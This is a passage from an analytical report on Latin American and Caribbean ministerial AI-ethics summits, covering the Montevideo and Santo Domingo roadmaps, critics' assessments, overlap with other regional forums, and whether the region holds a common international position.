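| 2.1 Framework of AI skills | Possibly an open course on AI skills |
| 2.2 Workshops for leaders | None named |
| 3.1 Gender forum and guide | Training in gender mainstreaming |
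| 3.2 Study of racism and public security | None named |
| 4.1 Guide to environmental uses of AI | None named |
| 4.2 Study of environmental risks | None named |
| 5.1 Study of demand for computing | Studies and workshops on technological infrastructure |
| 5.2 Guidelines on training data | Regional data infrastructure standard; studies and workshops on data sandboxes |

The OECD and SciDev.Net describe the training differently. The OECD describes an open online course on gender mainstreaming in AI, while SciDev.Net lists an open course on AI skills and separate training on including gender perspectives in public policy. If the OECD is right, there may be only one course, and the skills framework has no obvious successor.

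When governments plan a new product on an old subject, they may be building on finished work or still trying to finish it. For example, they promised a study of computing demand in the first roadmap and promise further studies, along with workshops, in the second. The new studies could add detail on costs or locations if the original exists. Otherwise, governments have given themselves another year for the same task.

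The data products go further than their predecessor, Product 5.2, which was a set of guidelines for national policies that each government could interpret in its own way. A regional standard could help public bodies in different countries exchange data or combine it to train a system, if they adopt the standard. Data sandboxes are controlled settings where organisations can try out uses of data under supervision. They could make it easier to open up data for training while protecting privacy.

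Officials can also use several of the new products more directly than most of the old ones. They can take a course or follow a playbook, but someone has to turn a study's findings into a decision before the study is useful. This fits the governments' description of the second roadmap as a move towards implementation, though they made a similar promise with the workshops in 2024.

### The Dominican presidency and the next summit

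The Dominican Republic took over the presidency of the Working Group at the closing session. DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the term as 2026–2027, the same period that the roadmap covers.

The Dominican Republic also leads Red Gealc, the network of the region's electronic government authorities, through Edgar Batista, who now directs OGTIC (Presidencia de la República Dominicana, *Reconocen la RD por impulsar la cooperación y la innovación digital*, 2026). The ministers at Montevideo wanted the AI process to coordinate with Red Gealc and avoid duplicating work. Coordination should be easier while one government leads both, but this benefit may disappear when either presidency changes hands.

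The OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo Declaration does not mention the intergovernmental AI council that governments had considered at Santiago in 2023. The Working Group, which is made up of officials, is now a permanent coordination body, and governments have given it some of the tasks that a council might have had.

The summary does not give a host or date for a fourth summit either. To keep the promise of annual meetings, governments would have to hold it by the end of June 2027, when the 12-month second roadmap also expires. If the Working Group has kept the first roadmap's schedule of six-monthly reviews, the first review of the second roadmap is due in late December 2026.

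## Whether the process is building regional governance or only declarations

The ministerial process has given governments a permanent forum and helped promote a common way of assessing how ready each country is for AI. There is much less evidence that it has changed national laws or produced a common position abroad. Supporters and critics both want the region's governments to cooperate and accept that the declarations are voluntary, but they disagree about whether voluntary cooperation leads to firmer commitments.

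### How outsiders received the Montevideo summit

Few independent writers have assessed the Montevideo summit in detail. The two most substantial assessments are by Muñoz, a former chief information officer of Colombia's government, and Levy Daniel, a researcher at the University of San Andrés in Argentina. Both wrote within five months of the summit, which was too early to judge whether governments would carry out the roadmap.

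Other writers mention the summit only briefly or not at all. Urriola Candanedo's *Ética para la Inteligencia Artificial*, an opinion article in a Panamanian newspaper, lists the roadmap's five lines of action while discussing the challenge that AI ethics poses for universities. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), includes the Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo declarations among the region's governance texts. Their inclusion is a sign of international recognition, but it doesn't show whether governments follow them.

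In *De la Red a los algoritmos*, García examines how civil society could take part in governing AI in Latin America. He uses the guidelines on data and AI that the Organization of American States approved in 2024 as his regional reference point and does not discuss the ministerial summits.

### The case that the process is building governance

Supporters of the process point to the limited capacity of many governments. Gisselle Burbano of UNESCO said in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* that countries often adopt AI faster than their institutions can learn to regulate it. She was especially concerned about women, Afro-Caribbean and indigenous communities, informal workers and children. She said AI can either deepen or reduce the region's inequalities, "depending on how it is governed". A government that cannot hire its own specialists can still use a method or training course that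 several countries have paid for together.

CAF and UNESCO had this kind of help in mind when they proposed a regional council in 2022.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, make the case for regional cooperation independently of the organisers. They argue that pooling resources and expertise particularly helps smaller countries, avoids duplicated work and can make regulation more predictable across the region. They also expect a regional approach to strengthen Latin America's position in the world. But they rely mostly on the Santiago summit, and they describe the aims of an intergovernmental council that governments have yet to create. They explain the potential benefits of cooperation well but give little evidence of this process's results.

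At Santiago, governments had complained that developing countries were absent from the bodies that govern technology, or poorly represented in them. According to Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*, shared data standards and joint oversight could give the region a "stronger collective voice", while differing national rules could let companies choose the most convenient jurisdiction. These benefits depend on common rules, but the ministers at Montevideo left the rules to each country.

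Levy Daniel is more critical but sees some promise. She credits the roadmap with "specific, actionable terms" and thinks regional initiatives could help countries agree on what AI safety means. In her view, these initiatives could also draw attention to local problems, such as AI models' misleading answers in Spanish, or the use of personal data for training in countries with weaker protections than the EU's.

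### The case that the texts are mostly declarations

Muñoz describes the region's initiatives as mainly "declarativas y no vinculantes" (declaratory and non-binding) and says they tend to lack technical specifications and reliable ways to verify compliance. Even a country that passed a law like the European Union's AI Act would need people who could test high-risk systems, and he finds that the region is short of both specialists and money. It also has only 41 cloud computing providers, compared with 308 in Europe.

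His proposed solution is nevertheless close to the roadmap. He wants governments to build their institutions and technical skills before they adopt complex rules, and says the roadmap reflects "una visión integral" (a comprehensive vision). If he is right about the order, workshops and practical guides are a sensible place to start, and the more serious problem is that nobody outside the process can tell how many of them governments finished.

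Levy Daniel worries that a new administration may disregard what its predecessor agreed. She also points out that the roadmap does not address AI safety. She wants Latin American countries to take part in the international discussions on it, and suggests that the regional initiatives could be a starting point for regional AI safety institutes.

Federico Lecumberry, a Latin American AI researcher who did not attend the third summit, commented on its results in July 2026. He is on the steering committee of Khipu, the meeting where scientists presented their own Montevideo Declaration in 2023. Lecumberry considers regional agreements fundamental because he sees AI as a "geopolitical issue", and he welcomed the new group of disinformation specialists. But he objected that the Santo Domingo agreement omits the word "sovereignty", which for him implies using knowledge generated by and for the region.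 The ministers at Montevideo had used the word without defining it, so dropping it releases governments from no specific duty, though it does remove an aim that critics could have held them to.

Luciana Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, is concerned about disinformation and work. She said there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information produced by generative AI. If so, the new specialists can help officials respond to false content but cannot give them a reliable automatic test for it. She also warned that schools and media outlets that adopt AI carelessly may spread disinformation and erase the region's historical memory.

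Benotti said graduates are finding it harder to get junior technology jobs, while experienced workers face pressure to produce more. She called regional coordination on this "very necessary". The work-related products governments have announced so far mostly concern skills and training, which would not protect people from excessive workloads.

### Do voluntary commitments change national policy?

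Burbano said UNESCO cares most about how many countries turn their promises into policies and govern AI better as a result. This is a useful but demanding standard, and nobody appears to have published such a count. The 14 completed readiness assessments do not meet the standard by themselves.

Some national examples come closer, although none clearly passes:

- **Guatemala** has no specific law on AI. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) presents the Santiago Declaration as a source of guiding principles for the country. This is a suggestion about what policy could follow, and does not show that the government has followed it.
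- **Uruguay** has set up a national business council on AI ethics, the first in Latin America, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America’s first national AI ethics business council*. UNESCO backs the council, which follows the UNESCO Recommendation. Uruguay already worked closely with UNESCO, so it might have created the council without the summits. The same doubt applies to its national AI strategy, which AGESIC began revising before the Santiago summit.
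- **The Dominican Republic** would be the best example of the three if its government has issued the planned AI ethics code and drew on the regional texts to write it.

New AI laws in the region also have a strong competing explanation, the EU's AI Act. Saverino, Trigo Kramcsak and da Rosa Lazarotto find that Latin American legislative proposals increasingly draw on it, and Levy Daniel agrees that it has shaped most of the bills. Brazil's Senate approved its AI bill in December 2024, two months after Montevideo, but the text came out of three years of discussion. Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024, between the first two summits. Both bills take a risk-based approach similar to the EU's.

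The EU is probably influential partly because its law gives legislators more to copy. Okolo and Raji note that the Santiago Declaration has no categories of risk, unlike the AI Act and the African Union's AI strategy. A legislator deciding which systems to restrict could use the European law's categories. The roadmap's method for designing regulation could have offered a regional alternative, but it is unclear whether anyone completed it.

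Binding laws can be weak too. Peru passed the region's first AI law in July 2023, but Levy Daniel reports that civil society groups consider it merely declaratory because it has no concrete measures for reaching its goals. A voluntary guide that officials use could achieve more than such a law. UNDP's (2026) report on a regional dialogue about governance also discusses the move in regulation from the "what" to the "how".

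The best evidence on whether the process is building regional governance would be a dated list of laws, decrees and strategies that cite the declarations or use one of the roadmap's products. Earlier drafts of those texts would help show what the regional work changed. Comparing countries that took part with those that did not, over several years, would also be useful.

A single year's ranking is not enough for that comparison. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026) cites the Center for AI and Digital Policy's 2026 index, in which Uruguay scores 10 points and the Dominican Republic 5, although both have led the Working Group. Argentina scores 9 even though its government has discouraged regulation.

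### Does the process duplicate other forums?

In the Montevideo Declaration, the ministers said they wanted to avoid "duplication of efforts" and to coordinate with eLAC and Red Gealc. Governments have since agreed to more regional work on AI, some of it on the same subjects.

| Forum | Its work on AI | Overlap with the ethics summits |
|---|---|---|
| eLAC | Digital and AI agenda with 36 goals, adopted in December 2026 | Computing infrastructure and skills |
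| Red Gealc | Cooperation between electronic government authorities | Use of AI by public bodies |
| EU–Latin America dialogue | Declaration of 2023 on bringing AI policies and rules closer together | Regulation |
| Ibero-American AI Alliance | Cooperation on data, language models and computing, agreed in November 2026 | Data and computing infrastructure |

The process overlaps most visibly with eLAC. Governments adopted eLAC's new agenda, eLAC2028, in São Paulo on 2 December 2026, as reported in 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). At the same conference, ECLAC presented a study of high-performance computing in Latin America, which covers opportunities for cooperation, and a guide to applying a regional framework of digital skills. The first ethics roadmap had promised work on both high-performance computing and digital skills.

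This does not prove that anyone did the same work twice. The Working Group could adapt ECLAC's general digital skills framework for AI and base its own computing study on ECLAC's. Duplication would be a problem if the Working Group commissioned a second study of the same facilities and needs.

The Ibero-American alliance is newer and more practical. Ministers meeting in Madrid agreed to create it on 3 November 2026. According to Notimerica's *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026), it will support a shared data space in which each country decides what to contribute and on what conditions. Members will also cooperate on AI models that work better in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages, building on projects such as Chile's LATAM GPT and Brazil's SoberanIA. They plan to match existing computing supply with demand, and may not build new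 regional facilities.

Countries that join must make a public contribution, in money or in kind. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) puts voluntary contributions at up to €500,000 a year. That is a modest sum for AI infrastructure, but the first ethics roadmap specified no government contributions.

Data standards are another possible source of duplication. The second ethics roadmap promises a regional standard for data infrastructure. In Madrid, ministers endorsed separate, non-binding standards on data protection and on interoperability in digital government. Officials could end up with two sets of regional guidance on how public bodies exchange data.

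The forums have different members and aims. The Ibero-American community includes Spain and Portugal but not Jamaica or Curaçao, both of which are on the OECD's list for Montevideo. The European dialogue aims to bring rules on both sides of the Atlantic closer together. Twelve countries, seven of them Latin American, signed its declaration in Madrid in November 2023, according to esmartcity.es (2023). The ethics summits differ mainly in using UNESCO's standard and working on gender, discrimination and the design of regulation.

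García warns that scattered AI initiatives can lead to fragmented rules and forums that barely coordinate. The burden is heaviest for small administrations, where the same few officials may have to prepare for every meeting. As Okolo and Raji point out, one regional study can replace many national ones, but this saves less work if several forums each produce their own. Globethics recommends aligning work on computing, data and talent with eLAC and subregional bodies, partly so that the work can continue when outside funding ends. The ethics Working Group could then concentrate on the subjects where it contributes most.

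Settling this would require the Working Group to publish its products so that others could compare them with those of ECLAC and the alliance. Joint studies, shared data or an agreed division of work would count in the group's favour, while separate reports on the same questions would support the critics.

### Does the region have a common position abroad?

A regional agenda is only a first step towards a common position, because governments must also agree on what to ask for in international negotiations. The most detailed regional demands come from civil society and universities, in a position paper that Globethics coordinated for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than two weeks after the Santo Domingo summit. Globethics consulted 30 organisations, partly at a meeting the day before the summit opened, and 18 are listed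 as endorsing the final version.

Those organisations want much more than the ministers agreed to at Montevideo. They call for a binding international instrument with a monitoring body and regular reports from states. They also want bans on lethal autonomous weapons, mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. The paper gives priority to harms people already face, but also asks for accountability rules for frontier models and for agents, which act with little human intervention.

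The paper is not evidence of what governments want, but it describes regional coordination as "still-incipient" and lists practical obstacles to influencing technical standards, including a lack of resources and the fact that almost all the documents are in English. The Working Group could help with both by sharing the work of following negotiations and translating texts.

Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay individually helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Okolo and Raji found that none of them had signed it by July 2025. Countries that join such talks individually can try to influence the text, but the region still lacks a shared view of it.

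Agreement proved hard in Madrid, even on a voluntary AI alliance that leaves each country in control of its data. Argentina and Paraguay both dissociated themselves from it, according to Notimerica's *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026), which does not explain either government's objection. Argentina also rejected the summit's charters on academic mobility and on care, so its decision may have had little to do with AI.

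Argentina and Paraguay had both joined the Cartagena declaration in 2024, and Paraguay is on the OECD's list for Montevideo. Argentina had also signed the 2023 declaration with European countries, a month before Javier Milei became president. Its later refusal partly supports Levy Daniel's warning about changes of government, although Milei was already in office when Argentina joined the Cartagena declaration.

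Andrés Allamand, the Ibero-American secretary general, called such dissent "absolutamente normal" (absolutely normal) and said there was consensus on the core of the leaders' declaration. The other 20 countries can share data and computing without Argentina and Paraguay. But a regional spokesperson would find it harder to claim to represent Latin America without a country as large as Argentina.

Strengthening sovereignty is one of the alliance's stated aims, but people use the word for different things, which may make a common position harder to reach. Lecumberry emphasises knowledge produced in the region, an idea that would lead a government to ask for research funding. Marco Llinás of ECLAC emphasises governments' ability to make informed purchases and avoid depending on one supplier, which would lead a government to ask technology companies for better terms. Leaving the word out at Santo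 Domingo may have made agreement easier, but there is no direct evidence that it was left out for this reason.

In December 2026 Llinás was still urging the region to speak "con una sola voz" (with one voice) in international forums despite its ideological differences. The governments' own statements at Geneva would be the best place to check whether the ethics summits have brought the region closer to this. Joint proposals, or the same specific requests from several members of the Working Group, would suggest they have. Coordinated votes at the UN and shared candidates for standards bodies would be stronger evidence, because they would require governments to act on a common position.
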